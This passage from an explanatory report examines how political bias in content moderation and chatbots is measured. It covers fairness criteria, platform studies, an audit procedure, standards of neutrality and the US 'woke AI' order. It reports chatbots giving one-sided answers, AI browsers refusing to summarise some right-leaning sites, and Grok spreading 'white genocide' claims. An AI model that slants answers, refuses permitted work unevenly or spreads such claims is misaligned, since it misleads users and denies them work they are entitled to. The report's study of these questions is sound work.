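The paper doesn't report the error rates needed to test separation, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the classifier flagged 10% of liberal articles and 7% of conservative ones, which would fit the published results. It would then have caught about 28% of the false liberal articles and 12% of the false conservative ones, while wrongly flagging 4% to 5% of accurate articles on either side. In that case, the lower accuracy on conservative articles would mostly come from missing more false ones rather than from censoring accurate ones.

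The researchers tried two repairs:

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.5% | 15.6 points | 1.03 |
| Reject option classification | 70.7% | 9.7 points | 1.01 |
| Disparate impact remover | 75.2% | 2.4 points | 1.06 |

Reject option classification changes the classifier's answers after it has made them. Where the classifier is unsure, the method tends to pass conservative articles and flag liberal ones. The disparate impact remover edits the features before training so that each has a similar distribution in conservative and liberal articles. If conservative articles use more exclamation marks, for example, the edit removes that difference from the data.

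Park and colleagues preferred the second repair because it nearly closed the accuracy gap. But it moved disparate impact further from 1, making the classifier less fair by the measure it had originally passed. The published figures also imply that accuracy rose to about 74% on conservative articles and fell to about 76% on liberal ones, so part of the gap closed because the classifier did worse on liberal articles. A team that uses such a repair should publish the results for each side, because the gap alone doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell on either one.

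### Does unequal enforcement prove bias?

Accusations against platforms usually start from a simple comparison, such as the number of conservative and liberal accounts that a company has suspended. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The platform acts against a larger share of conservatives than of liberals.
2. Conservatives and liberals break its rules equally often and equally seriously.
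3. A platform that applied its rules without bias would treat equal rule-breaking equally.

These premises imply that the platform is biased. The argument is valid, and the third premise is hard to reject. The evidence for the first is good, at least for the platforms and years researchers have studied. The second premise is weak, and people who make the argument often leave it unstated. Without it, a difference in suspensions only shows that independence fails, which would also happen on a platform that made no mistakes.

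Showing that the second premise is false removes one argument that a platform is biased, but it doesn't prove that the platform is fair. A company could suspend conservatives too often even if they break its rules more, and the rules themselves could favour one side.

Moderators sometimes remove comments for their politics. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) drew on 2.8 million comments that volunteer moderators had removed from 100 Reddit communities. It lists opposing views about Donald Trump among the common reasons for removal, and whether moderators removed support for him or criticism of him depended on the community. An audit that pooled these communities might find equal removal rates for both sides, because the opposite biases could cancel out.

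### Comments on YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) tested the second premise with 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos that fact-checkers had assessed. They collected the comments in January 2018 and counted any that had disappeared by June as removed. The removal rate was 4.20% under right-leaning videos and 2.35% under left-leaning ones.

Comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swearing, a category that included racial slurs. The videos had more dislikes, and fact-checkers had rated them false more often. To account for such differences, the researchers calculated a propensity score for each comment, the estimated probability that a comment with those features would be under a right-leaning video. They matched comments with similar scores from the two sides. After matching, the removal rates were 2.52% and 2.51%. The 95% interval for the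 difference ran from −0.17 to +0.16 percentage points, so any remaining average bias was probably small.

In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (2020), Jiang and colleagues presented the same data as a test of two fairness criteria. Independence failed. Separation held, in the form

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J),

where J is a set of "justifiable" reasons for removing a comment. This is looser than comparing error rates, because nobody had judged whether each comment broke YouTube's rules. The result depends on what the researchers put into J.

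Some of the variables they adjusted for, such as slurs, are easy to defend, but others are harder to justify. They adjusted for the number of dislikes, on the grounds that unpopular videos attract more complaints. But if liberals dislike and report conservative videos for political reasons, this adjustment would hide the resulting bias. They also adjusted for whether a channel was politically extreme. Comments under extreme channels were about 50% more likely to disappear than similar comments elsewhere, and the data contained more extreme channels on the right. Posting under an extreme channel isn't an offence, so a critic could reasonably leave that variable out.

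The study is also weaker evidence about conservative speakers than its subject suggests, because it labels comments by the leaning of the video's channel. A liberal's angry comment under a conservative video therefore counts as right-leaning. The researchers also couldn't tell whether YouTube, the channel's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The left-right result didn't change when they simulated different rates of self-deletion, up to half of all removals, but the simulation assumed that commenters on both sides deleted their own comments equally often.

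### Suspended accounts and Community Notes

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), published in *Nature*, examines suspensions among a sample of 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

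The researchers then compared the news that the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people, with equal numbers from each side, rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the other group. David Rand, one of the researchers, adds in Jackson's *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (2025) that the pattern held when only conservatives rated the sites. In simulations, a politically neutral rule against sharing low-quality news would still have suspended far more of the Trump group.

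The conservative raters' answers are the most persuasive part of this evidence because liberal bias can't easily explain them. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025) also found that conservative users shared lower-quality news on each of seven platforms. This evidence makes the second premise very doubtful for misinformation on the platforms studied.

It is less clear that misinformation caused the suspensions. According to another contributor to Jackson's article, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Those removals fell within the study's nine months. The simulations show that a neutral policy could have produced a large gap, but they don't show that Twitter applied such a policy. Mosleh accepts that the analysis can't rule out bias by Twitter.

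Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided expert ratings altogether by using Community Notes, X's system for finding agreement across camps. They analysed 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024:

| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
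| Helpful notes | 5,911 | 13,658 |

Republican posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democratic posts. Posting volume does not seem to explain the gap, since Democrats wrote more of the posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts. Nor does the gap seem to arise because most note-writers are Democrats who target Republicans. If it did, the requirement for agreement should have made the gap smaller among helpful notes than among proposed notes, but it was larger.

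These checks are useful but don't fully account for how many people saw each post. The random sample counts posts, but a post usually needs an audience before anybody writes a note about it. If Republican posts reached more people in 2023 and 2024, they would have attracted more notes even with the same share of false claims. The researchers adjusted for followers and topic when they analysed which proposed notes succeeded, but that doesn't correct for differences in which posts received proposed notes.

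People also differ in which posts they choose for checking. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites research showing that note-writers more often pick Republican posts, while users who request notes more often pick Democratic ones. *Request a Note* (2025) estimates that requests led one of the system's top writers to write a note on only 12.1% of requested posts. An audit based on requests could therefore start from quite a different set of suspect posts than one based on notes.

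Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the system's design leaves too many polarising posts without a note. The published notes are therefore better evidence about posts that both camps recognise as misleading than about all false posts. Nobody knows whether the missing notes would raise or lower the ratio of 2.3.

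### The critics' reply

Many conservatives would reject this conclusion even if they accepted all these numbers, and Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University explain why in Jackson's article. If fact-checkers and researchers are too quick to call conservative claims false, their labels will make conservatives appear to share more misinformation. A platform with the same bias will then seem to enforce its rules fairly. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes in the same article that 90% of the misinformation experts in one 2023 survey leaned left.

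This objection is strong against an audit that relies on a single group of experts. It is weaker against the *Nature* study, where conservatives gave similar answers, and against Community Notes. To maintain it there, a critic would have to argue that ordinary conservatives have adopted the experts' view of which news sites to trust. That is possible for well-known sites, which people may rate by reputation, but it is hard to test, and at some point the objection would rule out any evidence.

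A more specific problem is that the 60 ratings in the *Nature* study describe whole news sites. Park and colleagues compared outlet-level labels with their coders' labels for individual articles. The labels for political leaning nearly always matched, but the labels for credibility matched only 51% of the time. Bipartisan Report, a left-wing site, had an "unreliable" label, but the coders rated only 12 of its 76 articles false or partly false. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the press, had a "reliable" label, but the coders rated 32 of its 79 articles false or partly false. Their definition was broad, since one exaggerated major claim was enough for an article to count. Even so, a person's links to low-rated sites are an uncertain guide to how many false articles that person shared.

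### How the labels decide the verdict

An audit for political bias needs labels for which side each text is on and whether it breaks the rule. The auditor uses these labels to judge whether someone else's labels were fair. But people make the audit's labels too, often with the same disagreements that led to the accusation of bias.

Park and colleagues' counts show how much this can matter. If one classifier perfectly reproduced the coders' article-level credibility labels and another perfectly reproduced the outlet-level labels, each could be audited against the other's ground truth. The table covers the 662 articles from outlets with a left or right label, and the first figure in each cell is for left-wing outlets.

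| Classifier reproduces | Audit uses | Accurate articles wrongly flagged | False articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article labels | Article labels | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Article labels | Outlet labels | 12% / 36% | 68% / 68% |
| Outlet labels | Outlet labels | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Outlet labels | Article labels | 54% / 52% | 19% / 53% |

Changing the labels changes the measured errors of both classifiers, even though the classifiers stay the same. The first classifier is perfect under article-level labels, but under outlet-level labels it appears heavily biased against the right, because it wrongly flags three times as large a share of accurate articles from the right as from the left. The second is perfect under outlet-level labels, but under article-level labels it lets through more than half of the false articles from right-wing outlets and only a fifth of those from left-wing ones.

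The base rates also reverse. By the outlet-level labels, 60% of the articles from left-wing outlets and 50% of those from right-wing ones were false. By the article-level labels, the shares were 22% for liberal articles and 37% for conservative ones. The outlet-level shares partly reflect how the researchers drew their sample, but an auditor who received only the finished dataset might not know that.

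The results of Jiang and colleagues' YouTube study also depended on assumptions about fact-checkers' bias. When they assumed that fact-checkers were strongly biased against conservatives, and so counted right-leaning videos rated "half true" or "mostly true" as true, comment removal looked biased against the right, while the opposite assumption made it look biased against the left. Assuming a weaker bias that affected only "mostly true" videos didn't change the study's conclusion.

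The YouTube result also depended on how channels were labelled. The researchers had called a channel left or right according to whether its audience score was below or above zero. When they dropped channels close to zero, the result no longer held, and the measured bias switched between being against the left and against the right as the cut-off moved. In Renault and colleagues' study, the ratio of helpful notes was 1.7 with one method of inferring users' politics and 2.1 with another. The main figure of 2.3 came from combining both methods with a language model's analysis of users' posts. The gap varied in size but stayed in the same direction, which makes that finding more robust than the YouTube result.

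Chouldechova raises a similar worry about the labels used to audit COMPAS, because the data record who was caught reoffending, and many reoffenders are never caught. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that label errors in the test data make a fairness audit unreliable. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic misinformation detection*, point out that anyone who builds a misinformation detector has to take a position on which sources count as true. Anyone who audits a detector has to take a position on this too.

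An audit can still be informative, because the auditor can calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the verdict. In Park and colleagues' sample, the base rates would be equal if about 51 of the 112 "false" labels on conservative articles were wrong and every other label was correct. They would also be equal if the coders had missed about 64 false articles among the 317 liberal ones they called true. The coders agreed only moderately on credibility, with an alpha of 0.73, so some errors are likely. A one-sided error that large would be surprising, but a reader with a narrower idea of "partly false" might disagree with many of the "false" labels.

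*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) did this kind of analysis for COMPAS. It assumed that white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but that the police had caught fewer of them. Under most versions of that assumption, the disparities in error rates were larger than in the recorded data. Equal base rates therefore don't guarantee that a gap disappears, because the gap also depends on which labels are wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) adds that unrealistic assumptions can make such an analysis dangerously misleading, so an auditor should explain why each assumed error is plausible.

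### An audit with several sets of labels

The best protection against this circularity is to repeat the test with labels from people who disagree. An audit of a misinformation classifier or political ad filter could follow these steps.

1. Write down which decision the classifier affects and which error does more harm. If a flag blocks an advertisement, compare false positive rates first. If it only adds a warning, precision may matter more. Choose the main measure and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results.

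2. Draw a random sample from everything the classifier processed, including texts it didn't flag. A sample of flagged texts can show precision but not how many violations the classifier missed. If flags are rare, sample them more heavily and weight the results to correct for it. Decide whether to count texts, accounts or views, because a few popular posts can dominate a count of views.

3. Get at least two sets of leaning labels. One could come from annotators who read each text without its source, and the other from the author's party or the outlet's audience. Keep the original scores so that the cut-offs can be moved.

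4. Get at least three sets of violation labels, from left-leaning annotators, right-leaning annotators and people trained in the platform's written policy. Hide the author, the outlet and the classifier's answer from all of them. Label individual texts, since an outlet's reputation says little about whether a particular article is accurate.

5. Calculate the flag rate, false positive rate, false negative rate and precision for each side under every combination of labels. Two sets of leaning labels and three sets of violation labels give six versions of the audit. Add the results for a program that flags nothing, which would have exposed the problem with Park and colleagues' accuracy gap immediately.

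6. Give a margin of error for every gap. With 300 accurate texts on each side and false positive rates of 5% and 11%, the margin for the difference is about 4 percentage points. A sample with only 20 violations on each side can't show much about how many the classifier misses.

7. Swap the names of parties and politicians in a separate set of texts and count how often the classifier's answer changes. This needs no violation labels, although the auditor should exclude claims that the swap would make true or false. It can detect a direct reaction to names, but not a bias against one side's usual topics or style.

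8. Publish all the versions, including those that conflict. If right-leaning texts have a higher false positive rate in all six, the classifier probably does have a problem, and the team should fix it. If the gap appears only with one group's violation labels, report that the verdict depends on whose definition of a violation is used, and publish the texts on which the groups disagree. The platform then has to decide which definition it will enforce, and no further calculation of error rates can make that decision for it.

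## Choosing a standard of political neutrality

An audit can show that a classifier makes more mistakes on one side's content, but whether the classifier is neutral depends on what its builder means by "neutral". Builders use at least five standards, which tend to give the same result on easy questions but give different results on a factual claim that only one party disputes.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Courts, recounts and Donald Trump's attorney general didn't find enough fraud to change the result, but most Republicans have told pollsters that Joe Biden didn't win legitimately. The table compares that question with one about values.

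| Standard | Did fraud decide the 2020 election? | Should the US abolish the death penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule for all sides | No, if every claim of fraud needs evidence | Equal care with both cases |
| Equal effects on all sides | Any clear answer hurts one party more | Whatever persuades equally in both directions |
| Midpoint of current opinion | Depends on the latest poll | Depends on the latest poll |
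| What both sides accept as fair | An account of the dispute, with no verdict | Each side's best arguments, in its own terms |
| Fidelity to evidence | No | Findings on deterrence and cost, with no verdict |

Applying the same rule to everyone is the easiest standard to check, because a tester can swap the sides. For example, a chatbot that demands evidence for Republican claims of a stolen election should also demand it for the claim that Russia altered vote counts in 2016, which many Democrats believed. There is no evidence for either. But somebody has to choose the rule, and a rule that names no party can still favour one. In 2024, a ban on advertisements about candidates' criminal convictions would have protected Trump without helping Kamala Harris, who had no convictions.

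Equal effects on each party are a poor goal for answers to factual questions. An accurate answer about the 2020 election is more awkward for Republicans, so a chatbot could only even out the effect by making the answer vaguer or adding something awkward for Democrats. The standard works better for a voting guide that shuffles the order of candidates so that nobody gains from being listed first.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a test that compares the leanings of language models with opinion polls. Polls are a sensible standard for a model that simulates survey respondents, but the public can be wrong. In a 2003 Washington Post poll, about 70% of Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein was personally involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The midpoint is also ambiguous, because the median American accepts the 2020 election result,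 while the position halfway between the two parties would be that the result is doubtful.

A standard based on what both sides accept as fair works well for the death penalty, since supporters and opponents can each judge whether a chatbot has put their case properly. On the 2020 election, this standard gives each side a veto, as Community Notes does. A standard based on fidelity to evidence avoids the veto but can't settle whether a state should execute murderers. It also requires somebody to decide which sources count, and a series of true statements can still be slanted by what it leaves out.

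Most systems would probably do best to judge factual claims by the evidence and treat opposing views equally on questions of value. Builders will disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values, so a politically mixed panel should check their decisions.

Developers should also check factual claims for accuracy first and score only the rest for political leaning. A classifier that defines leaning by party agreement could label "Biden won the 2020 election fairly" as left, because Democrats are much more likely to agree with it. If a developer then trained a chatbot until all its answers were labelled centre, the chatbot would learn to hedge about who won.

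### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers drew a similar distinction when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls separated neutrality of aim, where the state does nothing intended to favour one view of the good life, from neutrality of effect, where its actions don't change which views gain followers. He thought neutrality of effect was unachievable in practice, because any lasting set of institutions will help some ways of life spread.

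A company that wants to treat both parties alike has a neutral aim, even if its filter blocks more of one party's advertisements. A company that chose the ban on mentioning convictions to help Trump does not have a neutral aim, though its moderators might apply the ban evenly. Outsiders rarely have evidence of a company's aims. Effects are easier to observe, but judging whether they are neutral requires a baseline. If one party has twice as many supporters as the other, a builder must decide whether a neutral filter would take the same number of votes from each party or the same share of each party's votes.

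Most auditors avoid both problems by testing treatment. They give a system matched inputs from each side and compare the outputs, so they don't need to know anyone's motives or forecast an election. This is a reasonable compromise, but a system can pass such a test without being neutral in either of Rawls's senses.

### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue, partly on conceptual grounds, that no AI system can be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who adopts it has already taken a position. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are also political. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whoever is already stronger. They add that nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because intentions are partly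 hidden and consequences are uncertain.

People with political views produce and select a language model's training data, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next. A model that is balanced on average could therefore still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments prove different things. The point about tolerance shows that a chatbot can't be neutral between democrats and people who want to silence their opponents, but a builder may only want neutrality between two parties that accept elections. The point about intentions and consequences concerns what outsiders can know, and a system could be neutral even if no one could prove it. The argument about the centre is the strongest for classifiers, because many of them use "centre" as the label for unbiased text.

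In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Miceli, Posada and Yang argue that data always carries a worldview, shaped by the people who commission it and the conditions in which others label it. They say that calling a dataset "biased" wrongly suggests that a version without any standpoint exists. That seems right for political leaning, which has no correct value apart from somebody's definition. But some datasets can still be more one-sided than others. A politically balanced panel's labels also reflect choices, but they are easier to defend than labels from people who all vote the same way.

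Fisher and colleagues answer their own argument in a similar way. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Raz went on to reject neutrality as an ideal for governments, but his point about degrees doesn't depend on that.

Four of the eight methods apply to a single answer. A chatbot can refuse a question, give related information without answering it, present all reasonable viewpoints, or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. Each method has a drawback. Refusing only one side's questions creates a new bias. Even a bare fact can sound like an endorsement, as when a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%. Presenting every viewpoint makes answers long and may give a weak claim the same standing as a strong one.

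Three methods apply to a whole system. "Uniform neutrality" means that two users who ask the same question get roughly the same answer whatever the system knows about them:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the system, x the question, and K and L are two sets of information about users. "Reflective neutrality" instead gives each user a model that shares that user's leaning. The builder can also disclose the system's slant. The last method relies on the market offering many models with different politics.

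Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict whenever users disagree, so no single scale can measure both. Comparing how neutral two models are therefore requires choosing a measure first. Recent tests of chatbots show how much that choice affects the ranking.

### When models grade chatbots

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. The charged liberal question about the border includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded.

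GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, also grades the answers. It scores them from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, although this could be because the liberal questions were more provocative.

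OpenAI's test mostly applies the same-rule standard, since the substance of an answer shouldn't change with the slant of the question. But one-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so the score for an answer about the 2020 election depends on whether the grader classifies the fraud claim as legitimate. OpenAI checked the grader using its own example answers, which were written to illustrate objectivity but didn't score zero for bias. It gives no figures for how often the grader's scores matched those of human raters.

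OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If only 1% of answers were political, the rate of bias among those could be as high as 1%.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results for six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as asking for an essay supporting a policy and an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported. It also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model had refused. Fortune (2025) placed the report's release in the middle of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

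| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%, but Opus refused 5% of requests and Grok almost none. Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), which tells Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the gap of five or six points between GPT-5 and Claude is hard to interpret.

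This test requires equal treatment more strictly than OpenAI's, and it conflicts with fidelity to evidence on disputed facts. If a pair of prompts asked for essays arguing that the 2020 election was fair and that it was stolen, an honest model would give much better evidence for the first and lose marks for even-handedness. Anthropic separately asks Claude to stay factually accurate, so it presumably wouldn't want that model to change. The score is most meaningful for topics on which both sides have a respectable case, and someone has to decide which topics those are.

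### How well do the graders agree?

Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models are more consistent than people.

The agreement figures are less impressive after correcting for chance. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each accepted 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate. If the human raters accepted a similar share of pairs, their 85% agreement would be barely better than chance, which would suggest that people don't share a clear idea of even-handedness.

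Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer merely said that the issue was complex, or in which one side's answer was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The graders were therefore applying somewhat different standards under the same instructions, and GPT-5 was more likely to accept a bland answer as fair.

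Graders may also share a bias. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. Training a chatbot with such a grader would push the chatbot to the right of what people consider neutral.

### Asking users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall relied on the public's judgment instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans compare the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 per person.

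Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. People's average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

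Democrats' agreement is the most persuasive part of this result, since they had little reason to exaggerate a slant towards their own side. Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, and Harrison reports that users trusted them more. One neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides, whereas an answer from an Alibaba model called for abolition without mentioning victims' families.

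The study judges neutrality by what both sides accept as fair, a standard that is weak on questions of fact. Hall acknowledges that users may see a correct answer as slanted or an incorrect one as neutral. He also warns that neutral wording can reinforce the status quo. The researchers mostly chose questions about values, which makes their results more convincing but gives little evidence of how users would rate an answer about the 2020 election.

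Grok 4 came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, yet users rated xAI's models the second most slanted. The test and the users may have evaluated different versions, but both results could be right even for a single model, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still favour abolition when someone asks what the country should do.

Later results support the same conclusion. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a Washington Post analysis of answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. These figures can be consistent with the companies' own tests, because a model can treat mirrored requests alike and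 still take a side on a direct question.

### Do AI browsers reduce bias?

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, report that three browsers "reduce political bias" when they summarise the news. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to label the political slant of the articles and of 41,331 summaries, then compared the labels. On average, GPT-5.2 rated the summary less slanted than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. It also labelled the summary centre for about 95% of centre articles.

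"Less slanted" here means closer to the study's centre category, which also includes centrist texts. A summary that turned a left-wing column into a centrist one would therefore count as a reduction in bias, and the results can't show how often this happened.

GPT-5.2's instructions to ignore the views of people whom a writer merely quotes or describes may also have produced some of the reduction. Under this rule, a column that attacks a tax cut is slanted, but a summary that begins "The author argues that the tax cut is unfair" describes somebody else's opinion, so GPT-5.2 could label the summary centre even if it contains only the columnist's arguments. GPT-5.2 still labelled the summaries of most slanted articles as slanted, so it evidently didn't always apply the rule this way.

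Random labelling errors would have a similar effect. About 5% of centre articles had summaries labelled left or right. If all of those labels were errors, GPT-5.2 would also have mislabelled roughly 440 neutral articles as slanted, and nearly all their summaries would appear to reduce slant. That would account for about a quarter of the reported reductions. Labelling every article twice would give a better estimate.

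The browsers look different under other standards:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Left-leaning texts per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 | 1.18 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 | 1.69 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 | 1.08 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 | 1.08 |

Microsoft's Edge produced the most centrist summaries, so it reduced bias the most by the study's measure. But it toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, which violates the same-rule standard. Its summaries as a whole would therefore lean further left than the original articles. Google's Chrome and Perplexity's Comet treated the two sides about equally.

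All three browsers also softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest this is partly because praise often depends on framing, which a summary can easily drop, while criticism is often the substance of an article. They accept that Edge may still be biased. Edge described its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

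The study's accuracy measure comes closest to the standard of fidelity to evidence. The original article supported about 83% of the sentences in an average summary, with no significant difference between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. But a summary can be faithful to an article that is false. Accuracy can also conflict with neutrality, because an accurate summary of a one-sided column should make clear that the column is one-sided.

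The researchers excluded Breitbart and ZeroHedge from all these figures because the browsers consistently declined to summarise them. The refusals may have had technical causes, but an audit of equal treatment should count them, since both sites are popular with the right.

The finding that summaries are milder than articles is fairly secure, because it also holds for separate measures of anger and of stance towards each party. The claim that milder summaries are less biased depends heavily on treating the centre as unbiased. For Edge, applying the equal-treatment standard leads to nearly the opposite conclusion.

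### The US government's definition

In July 2025, President Trump made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

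The order therefore combines fidelity to evidence with neutrality of aim. It criticises one model for changing the race of historical figures in images, which is a failure of accuracy. It also applies a third standard, the same-rule standard, when it criticises another model for refusing to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other races.

All of the order's examples of ideology come from one side, including critical race theory and the concept of systemic racism. A model that presented systemic racism as one view among several might satisfy a general standard of neutrality, but the order lists the "incorporation" of that concept as part of the problem. An administration with different politics could replace the examples and keep the rest of the wording.

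Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, such as publishing a model's system prompt. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

The White House budget office turned the order into guidance that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance requires agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and to put the principles into new contracts. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. The guidance gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example but sets no pass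 mark. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Trump defended the order bluntly, saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). A more careful defence is that the government shouldn't pay for products that slant their answers, and the user ratings suggest that many did. The ratings also weaken the claim that vendors can do nothing about slant, since a simple instruction reduced how much users perceived.

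Critics raise different objections to the policy. Brookings asks what being free of dogmas such as DEI would mean in practice. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, objects that the administration's effort included no way to define or measure ideological bias, or to avoid becoming censorship. According to 商傳媒, the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, told the government that models give probabilistic answers and can't guarantee accuracy. It asked instead for a duty to make commercially reasonable efforts.

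Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim but thinks the enforcement is too weak. Vendors test their own models, and agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's main example is Grok, which remained in wide federal use after civil society groups complained that it had spread claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. If officials enforce a neutrality rule selectively, it fails the same-rule standard, however well it is written.

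By autumn 2026 the government had softened some of the contract language. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a clause that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes major contractors' objections to an earlier draft. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people and might become a pretext for rejecting a vendor.

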